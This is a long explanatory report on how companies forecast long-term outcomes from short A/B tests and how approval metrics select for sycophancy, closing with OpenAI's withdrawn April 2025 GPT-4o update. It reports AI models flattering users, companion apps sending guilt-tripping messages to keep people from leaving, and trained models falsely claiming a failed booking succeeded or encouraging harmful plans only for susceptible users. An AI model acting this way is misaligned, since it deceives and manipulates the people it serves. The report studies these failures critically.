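| | Work users | Curious users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
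| Return in week one, current version | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Return in week one, candidate | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Active after six months, current version | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| Active after six months, candidate | 66% | 10% | 38% |

The company's past data show who returned in the first week but not who needs the assistant for work. Four-fifths of those who returned were work users, so if returning early makes no difference in itself, 58 percent of them were still active after six months. Among those who didn't return, the figure was 22 percent. The index therefore predicts:

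current version: 0.5 × 58% + 0.5 × 22% = 40%

candidate: 0.7 × 58% + 0.3 × 22% = 47.2%

The forecast is a gain of 7.2 points, but the true effect is a loss of 2 points, a reversal statisticians call the surrogate paradox. Testing more users would make the team more confident in the forecast without correcting the error.

Most of the error arises because needing the assistant for work makes people both return early and stay, but the index treats the early return as the cause of their staying. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that hidden causes like this one make surrogate estimates too high. The rest of the error comes from the annoyance, which doesn't affect returns in the first week.

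Adding surrogates can make the prediction more accurate. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser that uses clicks to predict purchases. The prediction works for informative ads but fails for clickbait, which gets clicks from people with no interest in the product. Adding time spent on the advertiser's site as a second surrogate reduces the error. In the assistant example, the team could add the number of requests that users started themselves, which the follow-up message might not increase.

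A participant in the workshop described a similar way that a prediction can fail. Even if past tests show that engagement at 7 days correlates with engagement at 60 days, a team can send notifications every seven days and raise 7-day engagement without raising 60-day engagement.

### Netflix's check on 200 tests

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, compared forecasts with results for 1,098 arms in tests of Netflix's personalization algorithms. The long-term outcome was a daily measurement averaged over 63 days, and the index used the first 14:

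predicted 63-day average = b₀ + b₁Y₁ + b₂Y₂ + … + b₁₄Y₁₄

Here Y₁ is the user's measurement on day 1, and so on. The researchers estimated the weights either from the same users' behavior before the test or from a similar test.

The forecast and the 63-day result reportedly led to the same statistical conclusion about 95 percent of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a rule that always predicted "no significant effect" would have matched the 63-day result in about 79 percent of arms. The reported figures are also slightly inconsistent. The forecast showed no significant effect in about 86.5 percent of arms, compared with 79 percent at 63 days, so the two could have agreed at most about 92.5 percent of the time.

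For every 100 arms with a significant gain at 63 days, the index would have launched 65, along with about 17 others that had no such gain. It would never have launched an arm with a significant loss. The researchers calculate that Netflix would need about 53 percent more tests to make up for the missed gains, while two-week tests could allow up to four times as many. This assumes that the company has enough additional ideas and that they are as good as its existing ones.

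The 14-day and 63-day results agree partly because the first 14 days are included in the 63-day average. The study is good evidence that early engagement with a mature product predicts engagement two months later. Sigerson and colleagues report that more elaborate predictions often do no better than the same metric measured early. They expect this simple approach to work less well for radical changes to a product and for rare events such as travel bookings.

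### Learning from whole experiments at Google

Instead of asking which users stay, analysts can ask which experiments had good long-term effects and which early metrics moved in them. Each arm in a past experiment was assigned at random, so a hidden trait such as needing the assistant for work can't produce the same error. Google's *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* takes this approach and scores a proxy metric as follows:

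proxy quality = r ÷ √(1 + noise ÷ signal)

Here r is the correlation across experiments between the true effect on the proxy and the true long-term effect. Signal is the variance of the true effect on the proxy across experiments, and noise is the variance of the error in measuring that effect in the new test.

Suppose proxy A has a correlation of 0.8 but eight times as much noise as signal, while proxy B has a correlation of 0.5 and half as much noise as signal. A scores 0.27 and B scores 0.41, so B is better. With 16 times as many users, the noise in each proxy falls to a sixteenth. A then scores 0.65 and B scores 0.49, so A is better. The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the test, as Chou also found at Netflix.

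The researchers applied this method to 307 past tests of a recommendation system, using three metrics chosen by experts. Proxy quality was 0.302 for a combination of the metrics whose weights changed with the size of the test, 0.279 for a combination with fixed weights, and 0.258 for the best single metric.

A correlation of 0.302 is still low. If effects follow a normal distribution centered on zero, as the paper assumes, the chance that the proxy moves in the same direction as the true long-term effect is:

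½ + arcsin(0.302) ÷ π ≈ 60%

A coin toss would be right 50 percent of the time. Many of the true effects may have been so small that getting their direction wrong did little harm, but the calculation shows how uncertain a conclusion from a single test can be, even with the best available proxy.

The method also assumes that new experiments resemble old ones. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix chose 123 past tests because they resembled the future tests it wanted to judge. An AI company whose past tests mostly changed button positions or system prompts would have little basis for judging an entirely new model. The company would also need at least as many long experiments as metrics to combine, and few companies have run many long experiments.

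### Google's ad study and other reversals

Showing more ads on a search page usually raises revenue immediately, so it looks good in a short test. But people may then learn to ignore ads, which is called ads blindness. Suppose a company shows 10 percent more ads and at first earns 10 percent more. If people gradually become 12 percent less likely to click on each ad, revenue falls to about 3 percent below where it started (1.10 × 0.88 = 0.968).

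*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured this learning. The researchers showed two groups different ads, usually for about three months, and then showed both the same ads. Any remaining difference in how often people clicked had to come from what they had learned during those months.

To follow the learning as it happened, the researchers added a group made up of different people each day, drawn from users who otherwise saw the usual ads. Both this group and the long-term group saw the same kind of new ads each day, but only the long-term group had months of experience with them.

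Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, found that the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked determined whether they learned to ignore ads or pay attention to them. The team used this to predict long-term effects from short-term measurements, but it had few studies to learn from because each took so long. The effects were strong on smartphones, and Google cut the number of ads in its mobile search results by about half over two years. The paper reports that this was good for both users and the business, but gives no revenue figures.

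An AI company could use the same design to study trust. The two arms would use different versions of the assistant for two months, then the same model for two weeks. If users from one arm checked the shared model's answers less often, their earlier version had probably led them to rely on the assistant more.

Sigerson and colleagues collected other cases in which the early result pointed the wrong way.

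| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality signals, including one against clickbait, from its ranking for a random group | Views of posts up about 0.4% after one month | Lower overall activity after two years |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the holdback group's after three months |

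Most of the experts considered such reversals rare. Microsoft's researchers reported in 2012 that they had found no experiment in which a significant effect became significant in the opposite direction. But the experts thought reversals were more common when a change affects the quality of content. A new language model changes the quality of every answer, so reversals may be more common for assistants than for most products. The published cases come from feeds, search and advertising, and nobody has a comparable collection for chatbots.

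The workshop concluded that there is no substitute for a well-run long experiment. For an assistant, this would mean keeping a holdback group of users on the old model for months. The candidate model might be replaced during that time, in which case the experiment would measure the effect of a series of models.

### Meta's forecasts before a test begins

The methods above need live users to try the new version. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta forecasts the result of an A/B test before it starts. Meta has more candidate versions of its assistant than it can test, because each test takes seven days and uses up traffic.

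The researchers trained a classifier on records of past conversations to estimate how likely a user is to start a new session within six hours of the last one ending. Each candidate answers prompts from a fixed set of 4,832 examples, and the classifier scores its answers. The raw score is the average difference between the candidate's scores and the current version's.

The team calibrated this score against the results of earlier A/B tests to forecast engagement over seven days. The resulting composite is a weighted sum of four features, including the raw score and whether the candidate belongs to a higher, lower or equal tier of model capability. Meta hasn't published the weights.

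The study covers 489 comparisons between a candidate and its control, from 27 experiments. The first 286 include data the team had used to develop the composite. The team then stopped changing the formula and applied it to 90 comparisons from five later experiments, then to 113 from another eight.

The system predicts a gain or a loss only when its interval excludes zero. On the last 113 comparisons, the composite made 75 predictions. The A/B tests found 68 significant effects, and the composite had correctly predicted 58 of them. Precision is the share of predictions that were correct, and recall is the share of significant effects that the system predicted. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high:

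precision = 58 ÷ 75 = 77.3%

recall = 58 ÷ 68 = 85.3%

F1 = 2 × 58 ÷ (75 + 68) = 81.1%

All 17 of the composite's incorrect predictions were for candidates with no significant effect. Of the raw score's 72 predictions, 24 were correct and 31 had the wrong direction, and its F1 was 34.3 percent.

| Candidate and control | Comparisons | F1, raw score | F1, composite | Wrong direction, raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
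| Different tiers | 35 | 3.0% | 97.1% | 31 |
| Same tier | 78 | 63.0% | 66.7% | 0 |
| All | 113 | 34.3% | 81.1% | 31 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from comparisons between tiers. Within a tier, the composite's advantage was only 3.7 points. Repeatedly resampling the experiments gave a range of 0 to 11.1 points for that advantage, so it may not be real.

### Why the raw score pointed the wrong way

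In the 90 earlier comparisons, the correction came from the tier feature. The candidate and the control belonged to different tiers in 22 of them. The raw score predicted a significant gain in engagement for all 22, but engagement fell significantly in each. The composite predicted all 22 correctly. When the researchers removed the tier feature, it got all 22 wrong, while the tier feature without the classifier still gave the right direction every time.

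The classifier therefore didn't help predict the correct direction in these cases. It also helped little in the other 68 comparisons, where the composite missed the only significant effect and made 12 predictions that the tests didn't confirm. The classifier was more useful in earlier data, where adding it to the tier feature raised F1 from 48.2 to 77.7 percent.

The paper attributes the failure to unusually high scores. The 22 raw scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.71, while 90 percent of earlier scores for comparisons between tiers were below about 0.16. Six of the seven predictions based on high scores in the earlier data were also in the wrong direction. In *CharacterFlywheel*, a reward model similarly overrated version 12 of Meta's character chatbot. Meta doesn't reveal which tiers were involved, so outsiders can't tell whether the classifier overrated weaker models or people came back less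 often to stronger ones.

The forecasts came before the experiments, which is a strength, but the researchers chose their analysis, including the split by tier, after they knew the results. The 113 comparisons are also not fully independent, because some share a control arm and 100 come from four experiments. Weighting every experiment equally lowers the composite's F1 from 81.1 to 63.0 percent. Even so, on a separate set of 157 comparisons, the composite's F1 was 72.4 percent, against 46.7 percent for the best of five other evaluation tools in use at Meta.

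Meta uses the forecasts to decide which saved copies of a model and which system prompts to A/B test. Most of these choices are between versions in the same tier, where the composite's advantage over the raw score is uncertain. The study includes only candidates that reached an A/B test, so it can't show how many good ones this kind of screening would reject. Li and colleagues recommend having people review the forecasts and still basing launch decisions on randomized experiments.

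The team also tried letting a simulated user continue each conversation. On 130 comparisons, adding three simulated turns raised F1 from 68.2 to 81.9 percent. On a broader set of 218 comparisons, the gain was 6.6 points, with a range from −6.7 to 23.7, so there might be no real improvement. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) points out that simulated users can forecast long-term outcomes only if their behavior predicts what real users do in the short term, and real users' short-term behavior predicts what happens later.

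### A forecast is only as good as its target

Li and colleagues state that engagement is not the same as user welfare. Their six-hour measure, like any count of return visits, can't show whether the assistant was useful. Better calibration wouldn't solve this, because even a perfect forecast of six-month retention would favor a version that made people dependent on it.

The surrogate index could predict outcomes other than engagement. A company could follow a paid panel of users for six months, ask them whether the assistant's advice had worked out, and train the index to predict their answers. Long-term well-being would be harder to predict, since it depends on so much besides the assistant.

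The early measurements would also have to contain information about the outcome. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, an index based on the immediate ratings would have predicted almost the same outcome for the good and bad advisers. Checking a sample of each adviser's claims against the product specifications could have revealed the difference before anyone bought anything.

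## Why short-term approval rewards flattery

Any metric built on users' approval, including an accurate forecast of it, tends to favor answers that agree with users, because people often approve of such answers. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. A company that relies on approval can end up with a sycophantic model by training on approval or by using it to choose between models.

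In training, developers use thumbs-up ratings or similar signals as a reward, and the model learns to write answers that earn them. In selection, which requires no training on feedback, a company builds several candidates, tests them on live users and ships the one with the best ratings. If the candidates differ in how much they flatter, the winner will probably be one of the more flattering ones. Both training and selection played a part in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

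Candidates can differ in flattery even if they use the same underlying model. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on agreeable chatbots, describes a Georgia Tech test in which researchers told eight models not to reinforce a user's beliefs just to please the user. In 1,280 simulated conversations with users who held delusions, this one instruction reduced answers that affirmed the delusion by 73.8 percent. A team that tests different sets of instructions may therefore be testing different levels of flattery without knowing it.

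### How choosing the winner selects for flattery

Suppose each candidate's score in the test is

S = V + bF + noise

V is the value of its answers to users apart from any flattery, F is how much it flatters, and b is how strongly flattery raises the score. Each quantity has an average of zero across candidates and follows a normal distribution, and V, F and the noise are independent of one another. The best estimate of a candidate's flattery, given its score, is then the covariance of F and S divided by the variance of S, times the score. Only the bF part of the score varies with F, so the covariance is b × Var(F), which gives

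E[F | S] = b × Var(F) ÷ Var(S) × S

E[V | S] = Var(V) ÷ Var(S) × S

Suppose b is 1 and V, F and the noise each have a variance of 1. Then Var(S) is 3, and the scores have a standard deviation of about 1.73. On average, the best of ten candidates scores 1.54 standard deviations, or 2.67, above the mean. Value, flattery and noise contribute equally to that lead, so each accounts for an expected 0.89. The part from noise is luck and won't last after launch. The winner is more flattering than the average candidate about five times in six.

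If flattery harms users as much as value helps them, the expected net gain is 0.89 − 0.89 = 0. Picking a candidate at random would have served users just as well, even though the winner's ratings look excellent. The table shows how this result changes with the candidates and the metric. All figures are for the best of ten candidates, in the units of the original example.

| Situation | Value | Flattery | Net gain |
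|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Test so large that there is no noise | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0 |
| Candidates vary half as much in value | 0.26 | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| Candidates vary half as much in flattery | 1.03 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| Metric with b = 0.2 | 1.08 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| Metric with b = 0.2 and four times the noise variance | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.55 |

A larger test doesn't help here, because it measures the effect of flattery as precisely as the effect of value. Testing more candidates doesn't help either, because the best of 100 would be 1.45 above average on both flattery and value.

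The third row is probably closer to real launches than the first. Engineers usually screen candidates for quality before an A/B test, so the finalists tend to be similar in value. If nobody has screened them for flattery, they may still differ widely in it, which gives flattery more influence on which one wins. Screening for flattery as well reduces that influence, which is one reason to measure sycophancy as a guardrail.

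The last row shows that a noisy metric can be the better choice. A survey sent two weeks later may get few responses, but if flattery barely affects them, choosing by the survey helps users more than choosing by a precise count of immediate thumbs up. A team that has measured a metric on a test arm where the assistant's answers are more complimentary can also use the result to estimate b.

Small biases can also build up. If the company tests ten new variations on the previous winner every month, expected flattery rises by another 0.89 each time. This is a case of Goodhart's law. In practice, b would probably shrink as the flattery became obvious, and it could turn negative.

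### Experiments on agreement and approval

The model predicts harm only if people give better ratings to a chatbot that agrees with them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that tested this with 2,405 people in the United States.

The researchers first looked at how 11 widely used models responded to 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose posts in which the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, but the models affirmed the writer's actions in 51 percent of cases on average.

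In two of the experiments, people imagined themselves in such a conflict and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. On seven-point scales, people whose chatbot agreed with them rated its answers 0.46 points higher than the others and were more inclined to use it again, by 0.61 points. They were also more convinced that they had been right, by 1.03 points, and less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by 0.49 points. A company choosing between the chatbots by ratings or intended return visits would have picked the one that made people less willing to repair the relationship.

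Asking users whether an answer was balanced might not reveal the problem, because participants often described the agreeing chatbot as objective or fair.

The experiments have two weaknesses as evidence about A/B tests. The researchers asked participants whether they would return but didn't observe whether they did. They also didn't test a neutral chatbot. The comparison chatbot disapproved of what people had done, so its lower ratings may partly reflect a dislike of criticism.

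*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports an experiment in which 391 people discussed a personal situation with either a flattering or a neutral chatbot. People rated the flattering one 0.54 standard deviations higher for emotional support and 0.73 higher for making them feel validated. Ratings of the chatbots' information and practical advice did not differ significantly. Agreement therefore raises approval even when the alternative is neutral rather than critical. A single question about overall satisfaction would combine people's views of the support and the advice, and the flattering version would probably score higher.

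In another experiment, 500 people talked briefly to flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots without knowing which was which, then chose one to continue with. All three ran on GPT-4o. People chose the flattering one 54.6 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

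Lee describes a similar study by the psychologists Braden Hall and William Hart, published online in October 2026. Each of 438 people chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One agreed with them, one challenged them, and one was a popular model left at its default behavior. People enjoyed the agreeing chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth.

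The default chatbot had much the same effects as the agreeing one, which suggests that ordinary assistants already lean toward agreement. But people can feel they have learned something when they haven't, and the study didn't measure whether anyone made a better decision. It also covered only one conversation on one kind of topic.

People also turned against chatbots that disagreed with them on social issues, according to University of Michigan research reported in Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* (2026).

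### Whether the preference lasts

The three-week experiment offers some evidence that people don't tire of flattery, so a longer test may not solve the problem. Participants in its chatbot groups had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports that, compared with people who used the neutral chatbot, those who used the flattering one consistently found it more helpful and felt better after talking to it. They also felt more understood from the start, and this gap grew over the three weeks.

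Extending an A/B test from one week to three would therefore probably not have changed the winner. The study can't show whether people would have chosen to keep coming back, because the researchers paid them and gave a $10 bonus to those who finished every session. The preference could also fade after three weeks, or once users discover that some of the advice was bad.

### When flattery doesn't raise approval

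Many people don't want a flattering assistant. In the three-way choice, 45.4 percent preferred the neutral or challenging chatbot, and those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. The average result of an A/B test can hide this minority.

Warmth is also different from false agreement. An assistant can be kind to someone while telling them they owe their sister an apology. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 804 people read replies that varied separately in whether they agreed and whether they sounded warm and human or neutral and machinelike. Agreement raised ratings of quality and the intention to return, while a warm style had no significant effect on either. A company can therefore reduce flattery without making its assistant cold.

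Warmth and sycophancy may be harder to separate in training than in an experiment. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher report in a 2026 *Nature* paper that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

Agreement isn't always a fault, because the user is sometimes right. Lee also points out that a chatbot may be accurate but cruel if it starts by arguing with someone who needs comfort after a hard day, and that a chatbot that always objects is as useless as one that always agrees.

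Ratings also punish errors, but only those that users notice. Suppose a falsely agreeing answer gets 0.3 points more than an honest one if the user misses the mistake and 2 points less if they notice it. If users notice a share d of the mistakes, the average advantage of false agreement is

0.3 × (1 − d) − 2 × d

This is positive as long as users notice fewer than about 13 percent of the mistakes. A programmer whose code crashes will usually notice at once, so ratings of coding help probably discourage false agreement. Someone who asks whether they or their partner started an argument may never learn that the answer was wrong. Ratings can therefore be a reasonable decision metric for some kinds of requests and a poor one for others.

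### Companion apps that delay goodbyes

In the selection model, F can stand for anything that raises the metric without helping users. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studies one example, messages meant to stop people from leaving.

Researchers had GPT-4o play a user on six companion apps, chat briefly, and then say goodbye, 200 times on each app. Across five apps, 37.4 percent of the replies to the goodbye were emotionally manipulative, such as by making the user feel guilty. The share ranged from 13.5 percent on Chai to 59 percent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for mental health and wellness, produced none.

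The audit can't show where the behavior came from. It could have come from training, selection, or instructions written by the characters' creators. Chai had published its work on training chatbots for engagement, yet it had the lowest rate of the five.

The researchers then tested the effects of such messages. After 15 minutes with a chatbot, 1,161 people said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could leave immediately or continue for up to ten minutes. A separate group of 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

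| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages per person | Further time | Intention to quit (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 0.23 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Demands an answer before the user goes | 1.46 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 seconds | 48 |
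| Says that it needs the user and begs them to stay | 0.93 | 42 seconds | 70 |

All five tactics increased engagement. The researchers traced the effects to curiosity and anger and found no significant role for enjoyment. They also read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in about three-quarters of them, people had repeated that they wanted to leave. Some replied angrily, and many more were being polite.

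A chatbot's hint that it has one more thing to say would be the most dangerous of these tactics in an A/B test. It produced about 16 times as many messages as a plain goodbye, and people's intention to quit was no higher. A team that used message count as its decision metric and complaints or cancellations as a guardrail would reject the begging chatbot but might well ship the hinting one. In a repeat of the experiment with 1,160 people, the hint again made people more curious without increasing their enjoyment. De Freitas and colleagues didn't follow people over time, so the effect on real cancellations is unknown.

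### Training on approval

Training on approval can produce more extreme behavior than selecting among the candidates a company already has, because each round of training builds on the answers that earned the most approval in the previous round.

Paid annotators also tend to favor agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analyzed annotators' choices in data from Anthropic. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer they preferred, according to the summary in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026). The 2023 paper also tracked a model during training with a reward model based partly on such data. The model increasingly adjusted its feedback on users' work and its answers to factual questions to fit what users thought. It showed no clear trend in repeating users' mistakes, so training doesn't increase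 every kind of sycophancy equally.

Asking annotators or reward models to also consider honesty and safety doesn't fully solve the problem. Sharma and colleagues, who found high ratings for some harmful answers in their study of Claude conversations, also tested a reward model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers. It still sometimes preferred answers with more potential to distort a user's beliefs or actions. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a more direct correction. It prevents training from making the model agree with users more than it did at the start, and otherwise keeps the model as close as possible to what ordinary training would have produced.

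In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when developers repeatedly train a model on users' ratings. They used small open models, mainly Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and had other language models play the users. In each round, the model talked to these simulated users, received thumbs up or down, and was trained to make the liked answers more likely.

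In one setting, the user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the model mentioned it. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded. In another, simulated users wanted support for harmful plans, such as taking drugs, and the model learned to give it.

The researchers then made only 2 percent of users in the second setting susceptible, meaning they would give a thumbs up to harmful encouragement. The other 98 percent rewarded sensible advice. Treating the two groups differently earned the most approval, so the model learned to tell them apart from descriptions of the users and encouraged harmful behavior only in the susceptible group.

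Attempts to prevent this were only partly successful. Mixing in standard safety data, even up to 75 percent of the training data, improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks but did little to reduce the harmful behavior. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the false claims of success, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

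The experiment shows that if some users reward harmful advice, training can teach a model to find and exploit them, even if they are rare. It can't show how many real users would reward such advice, because the users were simulated and the researchers decided in advance what they would reward.

An A/B test could easily miss behavior this narrow, because the other 98 percent of users dominate the average rating. Reviewers who read 100 random conversations, one per user, would have about a 13 percent chance of seeing none from the affected 2 percent. Williams and colleagues also found that standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no increase after training. They got a clearer view by comparing the model's answers to the same request from two versions of a user, one independent and one easily led.

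## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that flattered users. The update had won its A/B test, and OpenAI released it even though some of its staff had doubts. The company began withdrawing it within days. The case is unusually well documented because OpenAI published an account of its mistake and journalists interviewed many of the people involved.

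### OpenAI's review process

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed updates at the time. Engineers tested many small changes to the training separately, then combined them into one model, which went through four kinds of checks.

| Check | What OpenAI looked at | Why it could miss flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Math, coding, chat quality and personality on fixed sets of prompts | None of them tracked sycophancy |
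| Expert spot checks, or "vibe checks" | How the model felt to experienced staff who talked with it | They produced impressions, which are easy to overrule |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly whether the model would help malicious users; also answers about suicide and health | A flattered user usually isn't malicious |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | Flattery can improve all of these |

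The main safety evaluations could block a launch. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, but mostly to track its progress. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy.

### The decision to launch HH

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that engineers built many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes. The handful that scored best for intelligence and safety went into an A/B test. Four unnamed employees said users preferred the answers of one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

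OpenAI had screened the finalists for quality but not for flattery, so flattery could easily influence which one won. Checking preferences against return visits wouldn't have exposed the problem, because HH did better on both.

The warning came from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. One member told the reporters that the team thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language.

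The two accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI says some testers felt the behavior was slightly off, but its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. Three unnamed employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI mainly lacked a measurement if the testers felt only a vague unease, but if they had named the problem, the company had the information it needed and gave it too little weight.

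OpenAI says it had to choose between the testers' subjective doubts and good results everywhere else. It launched the update because the users who had tried the model liked it, and later said this was the wrong decision.

### Release and rollback

The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day, when chief executive Sam Altman announced that the update had improved intelligence and personality. Complaints about flattery began right away. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential.

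By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The complaints don't prove that the A/B test mismeasured users' preferences. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the critics as OpenAI's most vocal users, and most people could have enjoyed the new version even if thousands posted angry complaints. Someone in a small test also sees only their own conversations. After the launch, people could compare screenshots and notice that ChatGPT was calling other users geniuses too.

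OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend but didn't publish the figures in its account. It said it pulled the update because of the model's behavior, so return visits may still have been higher than before at that point. HH is therefore good evidence that a model can win on preference and return visits while behaving in a way its maker considers unacceptable, but it provides no evidence that users would have tired of the flattery or that a longer test would have picked a different winner.

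The size of HH's advantage is also unknown. OpenAI's account omits the number of users in the test, its length, the gain in return visits and any confidence interval. "More likely to come back daily" could describe a rise in the daily active share from 30.0 to 30.1 percent, or from 30 to 33. The smaller rise would have been a weak reason to overrule the expert testers, but the larger one would have been very tempting for a company that needed to grow.

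### The version OpenAI went back to

The restored version, known internally as GG, dated from late March. Altman wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of those updates. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing gains in math, science and coding.

If GG was the control in the test of HH, even a guardrail on sycophancy might not have been enough, because it would have compared HH with a version that was already too sycophantic. If each of four updates is slightly more sycophantic than the last but stays within the guardrail's margin, all four pass. A fixed ceiling on the share of sycophantic answers would prevent this drift.

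The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. HH was available to everyone for only a few days, so it can't explain most of a problem that lasted through the spring and summer. People disagree about how far any version caused these crises, and OpenAI is among those who say the question remains open.

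At the time, the company wasn't searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. When it later analyzed a sample, it found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. An A/B test with 100,000 users per arm would include about 70 such people in each arm and could reliably detect only an increase of about 50 percent. Across all users, even a 20 percent increase would mean 112,000 more people.

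### How training made the model flattering

The April update added a training reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory of past conversations also made sycophancy worse in some cases, according to the company.

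A simple example shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the other signals together score the flattering answer 0.5 points higher. If w is the weight on the primary signal,

honest answer's lead = w × 1 − (1 − w) × 0.5

With w at 50 percent, the honest answer leads by 0.25 points. Suppose engineers test three changes, each of which takes 10 percentage points of weight from the primary signal. Each change alone lowers w to 40 percent, and the honest answer still leads by 0.1. All three together lower w to 20 percent, and the flattering answer leads by 0.2. Only a test that measures flattery in the combined model could reveal this reversal.

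Reporting in The Wall Street Journal suggests that OpenAI began relying on user feedback much earlier. Schechner, Jin and Hagey describe a method called "local user preference optimization", or LUPO, in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (2025), which also appears in Low's *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (2025). With this method, ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a distillation of their choices.

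According to people who worked on the model, early versions trained heavily on such signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. But they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers. Engineers kept using the signals in later updates, although some staff warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

This account makes HH's A/B result less impressive. OpenAI judged candidates partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side preferences, and it had trained GPT-4o on both, so the test had the same weakness as Meta's test of heart emojis.

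One person who worked on the model told the Journal that the gain in daily users was a "wow" bump, well beyond a small but statistically significant one. The person was describing the general approach, as seen on internal dashboards, so the remark can't be used as the missing effect size for HH. Several other important details also come only from unnamed people.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Test users liked the April candidate | OpenAI, on the record |
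| They were more likely to return to it daily | Four unnamed employees |
| Some expert testers felt it was off | OpenAI, and an unnamed member of Model Behavior |
| Staff discussed its sycophancy before the launch | Three unnamed employees; OpenAI says hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag it |
| Training on side-by-side choices greatly raised daily use | Unnamed people who worked on the model |

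### What OpenAI changed

In its most important reform, OpenAI said it would treat behavior issues, including hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a release. It would do so even if the evidence was only imperfect measurements or staff judgment and the A/B test looked good. Under this rule, the doubts about HH could have been enough to block its release.

The company also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, improve its A/B tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. The Times reported that work on a sycophancy evaluation had already begun. Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

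In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. That may not be enough, since people preferred a flattering chatbot throughout a three-week experiment. An evaluation that scores the answers directly doesn't depend on users noticing a problem.

### Sycophancy in live traffic since the rollback

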